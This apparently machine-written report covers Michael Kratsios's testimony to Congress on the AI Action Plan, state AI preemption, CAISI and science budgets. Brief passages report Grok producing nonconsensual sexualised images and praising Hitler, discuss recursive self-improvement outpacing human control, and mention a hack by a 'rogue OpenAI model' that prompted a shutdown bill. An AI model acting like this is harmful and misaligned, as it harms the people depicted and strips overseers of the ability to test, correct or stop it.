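# Michael Kratsios's Testimony to the House Science Committee on AI and Research Policy

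## Who is Michael Kratsios, and when did he testify?

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology and coordinates science policy across the federal government. Since taking the job in March 2025, he has testified before Congress to defend the AI Action Plan, the second Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence. He has also defended the administration's research budget requests, which would give some science agencies far less money than Congress has been giving them. Lawmakers have asked him at these hearings about AI safety, the administration's effort to limit state AI laws, and the proposed cuts.

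Kratsios joined the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became the White House's chief technology officer in 2019, according to Hendrix's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025). He also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering during that administration. After Trump left office in 2021, Kratsios became managing director of Scale AI, a company that prepares and manages data for AI developers.

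When Trump returned to power, he picked Kratsios to run OSTP. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios promised at his Senate confirmation hearing to strengthen the country's work on AI and quantum technology. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025. The AI Action Plan followed that July, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) names Kratsios and David Sacks, the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", as its co-authors. When Kratsios testifies about the plan, he is defending a document he helped write, but other people had the final say on the budget requests.

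Kratsios was still director on 2 November 2026, when *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) disputed several claims he had made in a New York Times interview. There is no sign that he had left by early December.

### What OSTP can and cannot do

Presidents had science advisers long before OSTP existed, but any president could dissolve the arrangement, and Richard Nixon did. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that made the advisory office a permanent part of the White House. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a background report for members of Congress, describes the director's duties under that law. The director must advise the president on the scientific side of national questions, judge the quality and effectiveness of federal research, advise on research spending, and help the president's budget office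 review that spending each year.

Kratsios is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a position that does not require a Senate vote and allows for confidential advice to the president. His dual role touches on an old dispute over whether Congress can compel a president's close advisers to testify. The executive branch has argued that it cannot. Various congressional committees have rejected that argument, as had the only court to address it directly by the time Blevins wrote. Kratsios came to the House by invitation, and he thanked the subcommittee's leaders for it in his written statement in *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026).

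OSTP is much smaller than the agencies it deals with. The administration has asked for $7.965 million for the office in fiscal 2027, the same as Congress provided in each of the two previous years. The request covers 33 full-time positions, the same number estimated for 2026 and up from 24 in 2025. These figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the briefing paper for Kratsios's July 2026 hearing.

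The number of people who work there is probably higher, because OSTP has long borrowed staff from other agencies, universities and fellowship programmes, and those employers often keep paying them. In February 2020, under the first Trump administration, OSTP reported 25 political and career staff of its own and 34 civil servants on loan. A staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, while the official estimate was 33 positions. No comparable count is available for OSTP under Kratsios.

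Most of OSTP's influence comes through the federal budget process, which Blevins divides into four steps:

1. OSTP asks the agencies for their research priorities. Together with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, it then issues a memorandum on the administration's priorities for research.
2. The agencies draft their budgets. OSTP advises them along the way, but it does not review the finished drafts before they go to OMB.
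3. OSTP helps OMB check the drafts against the president's priorities while the agencies bargain with OMB over amounts.
4. OSTP advises on the results. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

All of this produces only a budget request, the amount the president asks Congress to spend. Congress sets the amount by law and need not follow the request, even on small points. For instance, in the 2026 request, the administration proposed folding the National Science Foundation's education account into its main research account. Congress kept the two separate, and the administration has proposed the merger again for 2027.

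If a lawmaker asks Kratsios why another agency should lose half its budget, he can fairly answer that the decision was not his. His office advises on the priorities behind the figure, but he did not have the final say on it and does not run the agency. A claim of ignorance would be less convincing, since advising on research budgets is one of his duties under the 1976 law. At the July 2026 hearing, he presented OSTP as a conduit for the president's priorities and denied that it was redirecting another agency's funds, FedScoop reported.

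The same division of labour applies to programmes that OSTP champions. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, pools federal scientific data and computing to speed up research with AI. The Energy Department builds the platform, and one of its under secretaries, Darío Gil, directs the mission. Congress had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems. OSTP coordinates the other participating agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body whose job is such coordination.

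### The agencies he was asked about

The largest sums in dispute belong to the National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent agency that Congress founded in 1950. NSF funds basic research and education in science and engineering outside medicine, and much of its research money goes to universities. In fiscal 2024 it was the biggest federal funder of university research in computer science, mathematics, the physical sciences and the geosciences, so academic AI research depends heavily on it. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, about 1,100 times OSTP's budget. The 2027 budget request for NSF is just under $4 billion.

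NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, sets policy and approves major awards. Trump dismissed all 22 of its sitting members on 25 April 2026. The seats were still empty in early July, two weeks before Kratsios appeared as the only witness at a hearing largely about NSF's budget.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the national standards of measurement, develops technical standards, and provides calibrations that manufacturers and laboratories depend on. It matters for AI policy mostly because it contains a small unit called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI evaluates American and foreign AI models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security risks.

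The 2027 budget request would cut funding for NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million, although about two thirds of that drop comes from removing one-time projects that Congress added for 2026. It would raise CAISI's funding from roughly $11 million to $27 million. An accurate figure for NIST's total budget can therefore mislead readers about the government's capacity to test AI models, as can using CAISI's figure to judge NIST as a whole.

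### The House Science Committee and its hearings

Two of the three hearings took place before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, usually called the House Science Committee. The House created it after Sputnik to oversee the new space agency, NASA. Its remit has since grown to cover most civilian research outside medicine, including that of NSF, NIST and the Energy Department, according to The Lugar Center's *House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chairs the committee. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and FedScoop expects Lofgren to lead the committee in the new Congress.

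The committee writes laws that create research programmes and authorise spending on them, but the money comes through separate annual appropriations acts, which can provide far less. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, more than twice what Congress gave the agency for 2026. The committee can question Kratsios about cuts, but neither it nor he has the power to set the funding.

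The committee exerts influence through legislation and oversight. In June 2026 it approved several bills that would write parts of the AI Action Plan into law or otherwise support the plan. It often conducts oversight by letter. In November 2026, for example, Babin and a subcommittee chairman asked NIST for a briefing on a manufacturing programme whose performance data government auditors had found unreliable, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

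Before a hearing, committee staff prepare a charter, which is a briefing paper that gives background and lists the questions the hearing is meant to answer. The witness also submits a written statement. The hearing opens with statements from the chair and the ranking member. Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* records that Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, had five minutes for hers at the January 2026 hearing. The witness then gives a short spoken version of the written statement, and members take turns asking questions for five minutes each.

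Answers count against those five minutes, so few members get far into a second topic. Scientific American reported that the January hearing lasted roughly two hours. Members can submit written questions afterwards, and the witness's replies become part of the hearing record. They can also write to the witness directly. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026), sent in August, accused him of dodging a question in July about NSF money for a programme led by OSTP.

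### His appearances as director

| Date | Chamber and committee | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | Senate, Commerce Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness | "AI've Got a Plan: America's AI Action Plan" | The AI Action Plan and the first steps to carry it out |
| 14 January 2026 | House, Science Subcommittee on Research and Technology | "Advancing America's AI Action Plan" | The AI Action Plan, AI regulation and state laws, with questions on science cuts |
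| 22 July 2026 | House, full Science Committee | "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science" | The 2027 budget request for research |

Kratsios's 2025 testimony on the AI Action Plan was to a Senate subcommittee. His first known testimony to the House Science Committee as director came on 14 January 2026, before a subcommittee led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) shows that Kratsios was the sole witness that day. He was again the sole witness in July.

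The table leaves out his confirmation hearing, where he appeared as a nominee. It may also be missing a more recent appearance. A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on the benefits of AI, titled "Innovation at Work", on 1 December 2026, but the House Science Committee's hearing list doesn't name the witnesses.

The House Science Committee's *Committee Schedule* for spring 2025 does not list a hearing called "From Policy to Progress: How the OSTP is Shaping America's Science and Tech Future", and neither do the longer lists in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Hearings* and POPVOX's *Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, even among postponed events. The committee held a hearing whose title began "From Policy to Progress" on 7 May 2025, but it was about the National Quantum Initiative, the federal programme for quantum research.

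## How did he present the AI Action Plan?

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after a public request for ideas drew over 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Hujber counts more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies in the plan. The copy Chiang posted online shows that Kratsios and Sacks signed it with Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter.

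The plan is not a law. Kratsios described it to senators as a set of recommended actions, so most of it depends on agencies choosing to act, on separate orders from the president, or on Congress. The White House grouped the actions under three "pillars":

- Accelerate AI innovation. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, according to the text that the think tank CNAS (2025) republished. Agencies were to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. The Labor Department was to open an AI Workforce Research Hub to study the technology's effects on jobs.
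- Build American AI infrastructure. Agencies were to speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power projects, and to train more electricians and other skilled tradespeople to build them.
- Lead in international AI diplomacy and security. The government was to sell American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and enforce export controls on AI chips more strictly, ExecutiveGov reported.

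Trump signed three executive orders the same day. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, they covered data-centre permits, AI exports, and ideological bias in the language models the government buys.

### Two statements, four months apart

Kratsios gave Congress two short written accounts of the plan. He addressed the first, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025), to a Senate subcommittee seven weeks after the plan came out. The House Science Committee published the second, for the hearing on 14 January 2026. Several passages are almost identical, so the differences are easy to find.

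| Subject | 10 September 2025 | 14 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Asks Congress for sandboxes and for limits on conflicting rules | Reports that OSTP asked the public about burdensome federal rules in late September |
| Data centres and power | Asks Congress to keep permitting reform a priority | Calls the removal of red tape "enormously successful" and promotes nuclear power |
| Exports | OSTP is helping the Commerce Department ask industry what export packages might look like | A call for proposals will come "soon", and a formal launch in the following months |
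| AI for science | Not mentioned | The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November |
| AI education | A White House task force has met twice | More than 250 companies have pledged support |
| Bias in government AI | One of the three July orders | Not mentioned |

In both statements he called the third pillar "International Partnerships", dropping the word "security". Neither mentions the plan's export controls on chips, although in January members of both parties asked about chip sales.

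Kratsios wrote in January that the administration had moved "from strategy to execution". He could point to one promise he had kept. In September he had told senators that OSTP would very shortly publish its request for comments on federal rules, and it did so within weeks. But asking which rules cause trouble is an early step, and he named no rule that an agency had since changed. He also claimed success on red tape without citing a number of permits, a shorter approval time or a completed project.

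Kratsios had firmer evidence available. In written answers to senators, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), he reported that the Energy Department had picked four federal sites for AI data centres and invited applications to build at three of them. He also counted more than 120 registered apprenticeship programmes centred on AI, with about 2,000 apprentices. Other people can check these figures, although they measure activity rather than results, and some of that activity may have begun before the plan.

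Both Republican chairs supported the plan at the January hearing, as Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records. Jay Obernolte, who had co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, said many of its 89 recommendations matched the plan, including wider access to computing power for researchers. Brian Babin called support for the administration's strategy essential to keeping the American lead, and asked Kratsios which parts would do most for the economy. Kratsios replied that he loved the whole report, then picked out data centres, regulation and research funding.

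Neither chair asked him to substantiate his claims of progress. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, did ask what one item in the plan, the AI Workforce Research Hub, would measure and when Congress would see results. Kratsios, who had signed the plan nearly six months earlier, said he was not familiar with the hub and would have to check with the Labor Department.

### The argument about China

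Kratsios's case for urgency depends on China, though he doesn't name it in either written statement and refers instead to "our closest competitors". He said the United States had a comfortable lead over them in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024, but he gave no measure of it. In January he also told the House that the United States had a very obvious lead in chips, models and applications, while the Chinese were "running ahead just as fast". Both claims can be true if the lead has shrunk without disappearing, but it is hard to tell from them how large he thinks it is.

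Kratsios then said that regulation slows the spread of new technology. His best example was a drone programme from Trump's first term. Companies tested drones under relaxed rules, and the results helped regulators write rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. The programme is decent evidence that trials can improve regulation, but it does little to show that AI laws reduce adoption. He relied mostly on the European Union's AI Act for that claim, saying it had left innovators there in a sad situation, but he cited no investment or adoption figures.

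The last part of Kratsios's argument concerns standards. He told senators that most countries had not yet settled on an AI supplier. If their programmers build health or farming applications on American models and chips, those applications will keep depending on American technology, just as applications built on Chinese products will depend on Chinese technology. This is a plausible account of how customers get locked in, but he didn't estimate how hard it is to switch. AI models may be easier to replace than telephone networks, since a developer can often connect an application to a different model without replacing any equipment.

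He had first-hand experience of a similar contest. As chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, he travelled the world trying to persuade governments not to buy network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He described this at both hearings, but his accounts differed. In September he said that the United States now had competitive technology, "unlike that time". In January he said that better Western alternatives to Huawei had existed and that the damage had already been done. If the West lost because it lacked a good product, having the best AI may now be enough. If it lost despite having a better one, price, financing and timing matter more, and a technical lead won't guarantee sales.

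Kratsios gave his most specific evidence of Chinese ambitions in an exchange with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. He said that days after the White House released its plan, China used a conference in Shanghai to propose a global AI organisation, based in that city, that would write rules for the world. The proposal supports his claim that China wants to shape international standards, but he gave no evidence that selling more American AI would stop China from doing so.

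Chip sales to China complicated the argument. The administration had just issued a rule allowing exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a capable AI chip but not the company's best. Kratsios stressed that the rule capped total sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers and barred Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres abroad. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asked what would stop China or North Korea from using H200s to design weapons. Kratsios answered that the Chinese already had chips capable of such work and that the government could see who applied for export licences. Foster was not satisfied, because a licence application does not show what the buyer later runs on the chip.

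### What happened to the export programme?

Kratsios called exports probably one of the most important parts of the plan. The product is what officials call the "full stack": chips, the AI models that run on them, and applications for uses such as health care or tax processing. He wanted the packages to be modular, so that a foreign government could combine American parts with parts from its own companies. They would also be small, because few countries want to train a leading AI model, he told the House, but most need enough computing power to run existing ones for hospitals and public services.

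The idea had some Democratic support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she wanted a "tech-NATO" of allies with shared standards. Kratsios told her that agreements to supply American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, reached during Trump's visit to the region, were the first big deals of this kind.

The programme started late. In September 2025 Kratsios told senators that the Commerce Department had 90 days to issue a call for proposals and that they would see it very shortly. Counting from the July executive order, the deadline was 21 October. A week later the International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency in charge, asked for comments on how to design the call. The Department of Commerce (2026) opened the call on 1 April 2026, more than five months after that deadline.

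Consortia then submitted 78 applications, three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for their growing commercial work abroad. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the programme now uses in place of AI. From 30 November, companies could apply for help with particular foreign sales, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

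The government has built the programme Kratsios described, but being selected for it does not guarantee a consortium a sale. Kim (2026) explained in *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1* that a selected consortium may get easier access to federal credit and priority when officials review its export licences. The commerce secretary evaluates proposals in consultation with Kratsios, as OSTP director, and three cabinet secretaries, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

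Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned before the selection that the government might approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Sales by the 33 consortia will therefore support Kratsios's argument only if some customers would otherwise have bought Chinese AI or gone without, and counting signed contracts won't show how many such customers there were.

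### The Genesis Mission

By January Kratsios was giving the Genesis Mission more attention than almost anything in the original plan. He called it the administration's "legacy-defining" scientific project and, without citing a budget, the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo programme.

Scientists would use AI with the pooled federal data and the supercomputers at the Energy Department's national laboratories to predict protein structures, search for new materials, run simulations and design experiments. Kratsios wanted to add data from NSF, NIST and possibly health agencies. That would require policies for sharing data between agencies, which he asked Congress to help create.

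In September, two months before Trump launched the mission, Young had asked him about automated laboratories, and he explained how they were expected to speed up research. A scientist sends the laboratory an experiment, and machines carry it out and return the results. An AI system can then choose the next version and send it in without waiting for a person. Repeating this many times could shorten research that depends on trial and error. It would help less where the delay comes from growing animals, following patients or building large equipment.

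An Energy Department official directs the mission, but Kratsios told the House that OSTP had "general leadership" of it, including work with other agencies, companies and foreign governments. Companies have a large role because, by Kratsios's estimate, the private sector pays for and performs about 70 percent of the roughly $1 trillion of annual U.S. research and development. He said more than 20 companies had agreed to take part.

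That support has since grown. In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). This is good evidence that companies want to participate. Scientists can use computing credits to access powerful models, but not to pay salaries or buy lab equipment.

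The promised results are much harder to assess. Kratsios said the mission would double the output of American research and development within a decade, and that work that once took years might take months, weeks or even days. He did not define output, and counting papers, patents or new medicines would give very different answers. AI could easily double the number of papers without doubling useful discoveries. When Babin asked what the mission would achieve in its first two or three years, Kratsios talked about recruiting more agencies and foreign partners but named no discovery or research target that Congress could check by then.

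### Who pays for the electricity?

Lawmakers at both hearings worried that data centres would burden people who live near them or share a power grid with them. Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked about the water that data centres would draw from the Great Lakes region. Kratsios pointed to the administration's commitment to clean water and said the public could comment on any change to the rules. He did not address how much water the data centres would use.

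Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how much data centres would add to household electricity bills over the next four years. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the number, though the official record attributes this reply to the chairman. Markey said that a recent analysis, which he did not name, put the increase at up to 25 percent, and that average bills in Ohio had already risen by $15 a month. Kratsios gave no figures but answered that no administration had been more committed to lowering energy costs.

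Markey and Kratsios also disagreed about electricity supply. Markey said the administration was blocking wind and solar projects that could power the new data centres. Earlier in the hearing, Kratsios had agreed with Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, that the United States could not compete by relying on wind and solar for almost all its new generation. Moreno wanted more gas, coal and nuclear power. He also asked how much more energy AI uses than an ordinary web search, but Kratsios had no good number for that either.

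Kratsios answered more directly in January, when Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, raised the same concern. He said technology companies should pay for their own expansion, citing a recent social media post by Trump. Microsoft had promised that week to cover all the generation costs of its new data centres. Kratsios added that federal regulators had made it easier for data centres to use "behind-the-meter" power, which comes from a plant on or near the site instead of through the public grid. He credited Trump with ending a Biden-era ban on the practice but did not identify the rule or order.

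This was a real change from September, when he answered a question about rising bills with a general promise of cheaper energy. But he was describing one company's voluntary commitment, and he did not propose a law to bind the others. The commitment also covered only part of the cost. Households pay for power lines and other grid equipment as well as generation, and Kratsios did not say who would pay when a new data centre requires more lines and equipment.

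## What did he say about regulation and AI safety?

Kratsios did want Congress to pass a law on one subject, state regulation of AI. The administration wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. By the time he testified to the House in January 2026, Congress had twice refused to pass one, and Trump had begun pressuring the states without Congress.

### Two failed attempts and an executive order

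Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws first tried to include it in the summer 2025 budget bill, H.R. 1. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, as Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reminded Kratsios in January, and the bill passed without it. Supporters then tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that Congress passed in December. Members of both parties objected, and Congress removed it, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*.

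Trump responded that month with an executive order. Members and Kratsios described its main parts at the January hearing:

- The Justice Department is to sue states over their AI laws.
- States whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome could lose federal broadband money, with billions of dollars at stake nationally.
- The commerce secretary, in consultation with Kratsios, is to identify those laws.
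- Kratsios and David Sacks are to draft legislation for a single national policy.

The order does not have the force of a preemption law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairing the hearing, supports preemption, but he said the order acknowledged that Congress would have to act. Until Congress does, a state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state repeals or amends it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the order unconstitutional. She also cited opposition from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general, who had written to Congress in November against hasty preemption.

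### The case against a "patchwork"

Kratsios argued against a patchwork of state rules at both hearings. In September 2025, he told Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that it was "anti-innovation" and gave more power to large technology companies with "armies of lawyers". In January, he told Obernolte that startups would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules.

This is plausible, since a legal team costs a small company a larger share of its budget. But Kratsios didn't name any startup that a state law had harmed or estimate the costs. States can also exempt small companies or write rules that cover only the largest developers. The argument supports uniform rules but not necessarily light ones, since a strict federal law would also end the patchwork.

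Some of Kratsios's answers suggest he objected to the content of state laws as much as to their variety. Cruz criticised a Colorado law that he said makes companies report AI uses that could affect some groups worse than others. Kratsios called the law a very good example of why preemption was needed. Beyer said Colorado's aim was to stop AI from discriminating in hiring.

Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, asked in January about his state's regulatory sandbox for AI. Kratsios appears to have answered that the administration wanted more states to do such things, though Lima-Strong's transcript credits the reply to Obernolte. Fifty different sandboxes would also be a patchwork, though companies would presumably like it better.

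### Would states lose protections before federal ones existed?

Lofgren said she would not defend every state AI law, and that California's governor had rightly vetoed some bills that went too far. She objected to stopping states from protecting people while Congress passed nothing to replace their laws. Beyer accepted that a meaningful national framework should come with limits on conflicting state laws, but said that only one of about 80 bipartisan proposals from the House AI task force had become law. That law, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

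Kratsios replied that the order directed him to work with Congress on legislation, and that the legislation should not override state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure, or on how state governments buy and use AI. This was a concession about the future law, but he did not say that the exemptions also limited the lawsuits or the loss of broadband money, and he did not offer to delay either until Congress had acted. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also criticized the threat to broadband funds but did not ask him about it.

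The child safety exemption may not cover every law against abusive AI, either. In September, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked for a promise that his state would not lose federal money over laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation and political deepfakes. Kratsios said he had no control over other agencies' budgets. Such laws also protect adults, so his answer in January did not fully settle whether states could lose money over them.

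He was also unclear about who would judge state laws. He told Peters that cabinet secretaries would decide which ones were too restrictive. When Beyer asked in January what gave the OSTP director power to overrule state legislatures, Kratsios correctly answered that the decision belonged to the commerce secretary. Beyer then asked whether Kratsios would have a say in the criteria, and he called it "a process to be determined".

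Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about state laws that the order describes as making AI models alter truthful outputs. She asked how the administration would determine what was true and whether the provision covered systems that detect breast cancer. Each time, Kratsios referred her to a White House budget office memo about which AI models federal agencies may buy. He said he wasn't familiar with the memo's details, and he didn't explain how it would apply to state laws.

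### What rules did he want instead?

Kratsios favours sector-specific regulation, in which the agency already responsible for a field also regulates AI there. The Food and Drug Administration would handle AI that diagnoses disease, for example, and the Federal Aviation Administration would handle drones. He said this in January when David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked whether the lack of preemption was the main hurdle to innovation. Kratsios said it was "certainly up there", then warned against a single set of rules for all AI, which he believes the European Union has adopted.

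A clear advantage of this approach is that an aviation regulator knows much more about aircraft than a general AI regulator would. It works less well for problems that don't belong to a single field. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised one in September, saying that people should be able to tell whether something was made by AI. Kratsios agreed that the government should keep funding research on detecting AI-made content, but he didn't say which agency, if any, should require labels.

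The gap matters more if Congress also overrides state laws. New York requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Beyer, and California wants AI developers to be more open about their models. If a federal law cancelled such rules and left everything else to sector regulators, they might not be replaced. When Obernolte asked where the line between federal and state authority should be, Kratsios listed the three exemptions and said he looked forward to working with Congress over the following weeks and months. He did not describe any requirement that the federal law would put on AI companies.

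He was more specific about relaxing federal rules. In September Cruz was about to introduce the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company that develops or uses AI request a waiver of a federal regulation. The government could grant the waiver for two years under a written agreement that made the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. Other laws would still apply.

Cruz wanted OSTP to house the programme. Kratsios backed the idea of sandboxes and said he was excited to work on making it law. Minutes later Maria Cantwell, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, asked whether a White House AI czar would decide who got an exemption. Kratsios told her those decisions belonged to the agencies. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state had just started its own sandbox, doubted that OSTP was the right place for a federal one.

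Kratsios also told the House that the administration was pushing back against global AI governance at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere. Hickenlooper asked him which organisations the United States should prioritise and what it should seek there. In a written answer printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, Kratsios didn't name any organisations and said "we totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control of AI.

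Kratsios told Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, that the administration had directed NIST to promote AI standards abroad that reflect American values, partly because those standards would make American products easier to export.

### What did he think CAISI was for?

Kratsios told Obernolte that one of the administration's big steps was changing the focus of CAISI, the NIST unit that evaluates AI models, from safety to standards and innovation. But when Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked how the government should help reduce AI's risks, Kratsios said NIST and CAISI should develop better ways to test models so that people could trust the ones they used.

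He had explained his reasoning to Hickenlooper in September. He said people tend to argue about what to test models for when scientists do not yet know how to test them reliably, and he called the state of the field "certainly not advanced enough". If NIST worked out sound methods first, he argued, any agency or industry could use them for its own purposes. This is a good argument because a bad test can make a dangerous model look safe.

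His other claim, that there is an "unfortunate overemphasis" on testing a handful of frontier models, the most capable ones available, is harder to accept. He made it after Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked about her bill with Obernolte to create standard, voluntary documents describing a model's performance and risks, which she compared to nutrition labels. Kratsios said such ideas were worth looking at. He also said most businesses would use smaller models adapted to fields such as finance, health or farming.

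He may be right about where most people will use AI. But the most capable models are most likely to be the first to develop dangerous new abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and other companies may build their specialised models on them. Kratsios did tell Blunt Rochester that several agencies could already test language models for biological risks. He did not say in any of these answers what should happen to a model that failed a test.

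He also avoided saying whether CAISI should be permanent. Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for each new administration to set up its own version of the same organisation, and asked whether Congress should write CAISI into law. Kratsios called its work very important and talked about what it should focus on. When Cantwell had asked him in writing after the September hearing to commit to the same thing, he promised only to work with her on legislation about NIST.

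### Why was the government still using Grok?

In the weeks before the January hearing, users of Elon Musk's social network X had prompted Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to produce thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent, including children. Federal agencies could also use Grok, under a deal that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, had made with xAI in September. Lofgren asked Kratsios several questions about this in a row:

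| What Lofgren asked | What Kratsios answered |
|---|---|
| Was he involved in the decision to make the deal? | No, he was not involved in GSA's purchasing. |
| Was the deal still active? | He did not say. |
| Had he tried to stop agencies from using Grok until the problem was fixed? | He named no steps and said he was not personally involved with Grok "in any way". |
| Had he briefed Trump on it? | He did not say. |
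| Had he raised it with the Justice Department or the agencies that regulate communications and trade? | He did not say. |

Because the questions came all at once, Kratsios could more easily skip some of them. He said that misuse of AI called for accountability, not blanket restrictions on the technology, and that federal employees who misused a government AI system should lose their jobs. He cited the Take It Down Act as proof that the administration would accept some limits. But Lofgren's complaint was mostly about images that members of the public had made on X. She replied that firing employees would not stop the government from paying Musk while Grok lacked a safeguard against this kind of misuse.

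Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, read out posts in which Grok had praised Hitler and asked whether Kratsios would commit to ending partnerships with AI companies that flagrantly violated basic decency or the law. He again said that agencies should hold employees accountable for misuse.

Kratsios had given a better answer in September, when three Democratic senators raised Grok's bias. He told Jacky Rosen of Nevada that the antisemitic output she described was obviously not "truth seeking and accurate", the standard Trump had set for AI that agencies buy. He told Edward Markey of Massachusetts that models failing the standard would face purchasing restrictions once the budget office had defined it. By January the budget office had defined the standard. Kratsios told Friedman that agencies had to follow it, but he did not say whether Grok met it.

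### AI that improves itself

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked two broader safety questions in January. The first was what responsibilities AI developers should have for protecting children. Kratsios said the administration was looking for gaps in existing safeguards and talked about teaching children how AI works, but he did not name any responsibilities for developers.

Whitesides then asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable one, which is then better at building the next. If each step took less time than the last, AI could advance faster than people could test or control it. Whitesides thought it irresponsible not to have a plan for this.

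Kratsios answered that the government should fund researchers who study the problem but should not regulate "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way". He said such regulation could cause more harm than good. Whitesides replied, "We'll see." Beyer later warned that what was theoretical now could be real tomorrow.

Waiting for evidence makes sense when a harm builds slowly and the government can correct it afterwards. It makes less sense for self-improving AI, because the harm might be irreversible by the time anyone proved it. Research could provide earlier warning, but Kratsios did not say what finding would persuade him that the government needed rules.

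Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat and physicist, returned to the subject on 22 July. He worried that a small, insular group of people was steering AI and recursive self-improvement, according to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*. Her account of the hearing includes no reply from Kratsios.

The next day, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky AI models. They were responding to a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The incident made harm from AI acting on its own harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it did not involve recursive self-improvement. By November the debate had moved closer to Whitesides's question, as the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urged Congress to act decisively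 on AI that automates AI research.

### What happened to the federal framework?

The White House later sent Congress the framework that Kratsios had declined to describe in January. There is no sign that Congress had enacted it by early December 2026.

Obernolte had meanwhile drafted his own proposal, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft, released on 4 June, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to undergo an audit twice a year. This was at least an attempt to meet Lofgren's objection by adding some federal duties to the limits on states.

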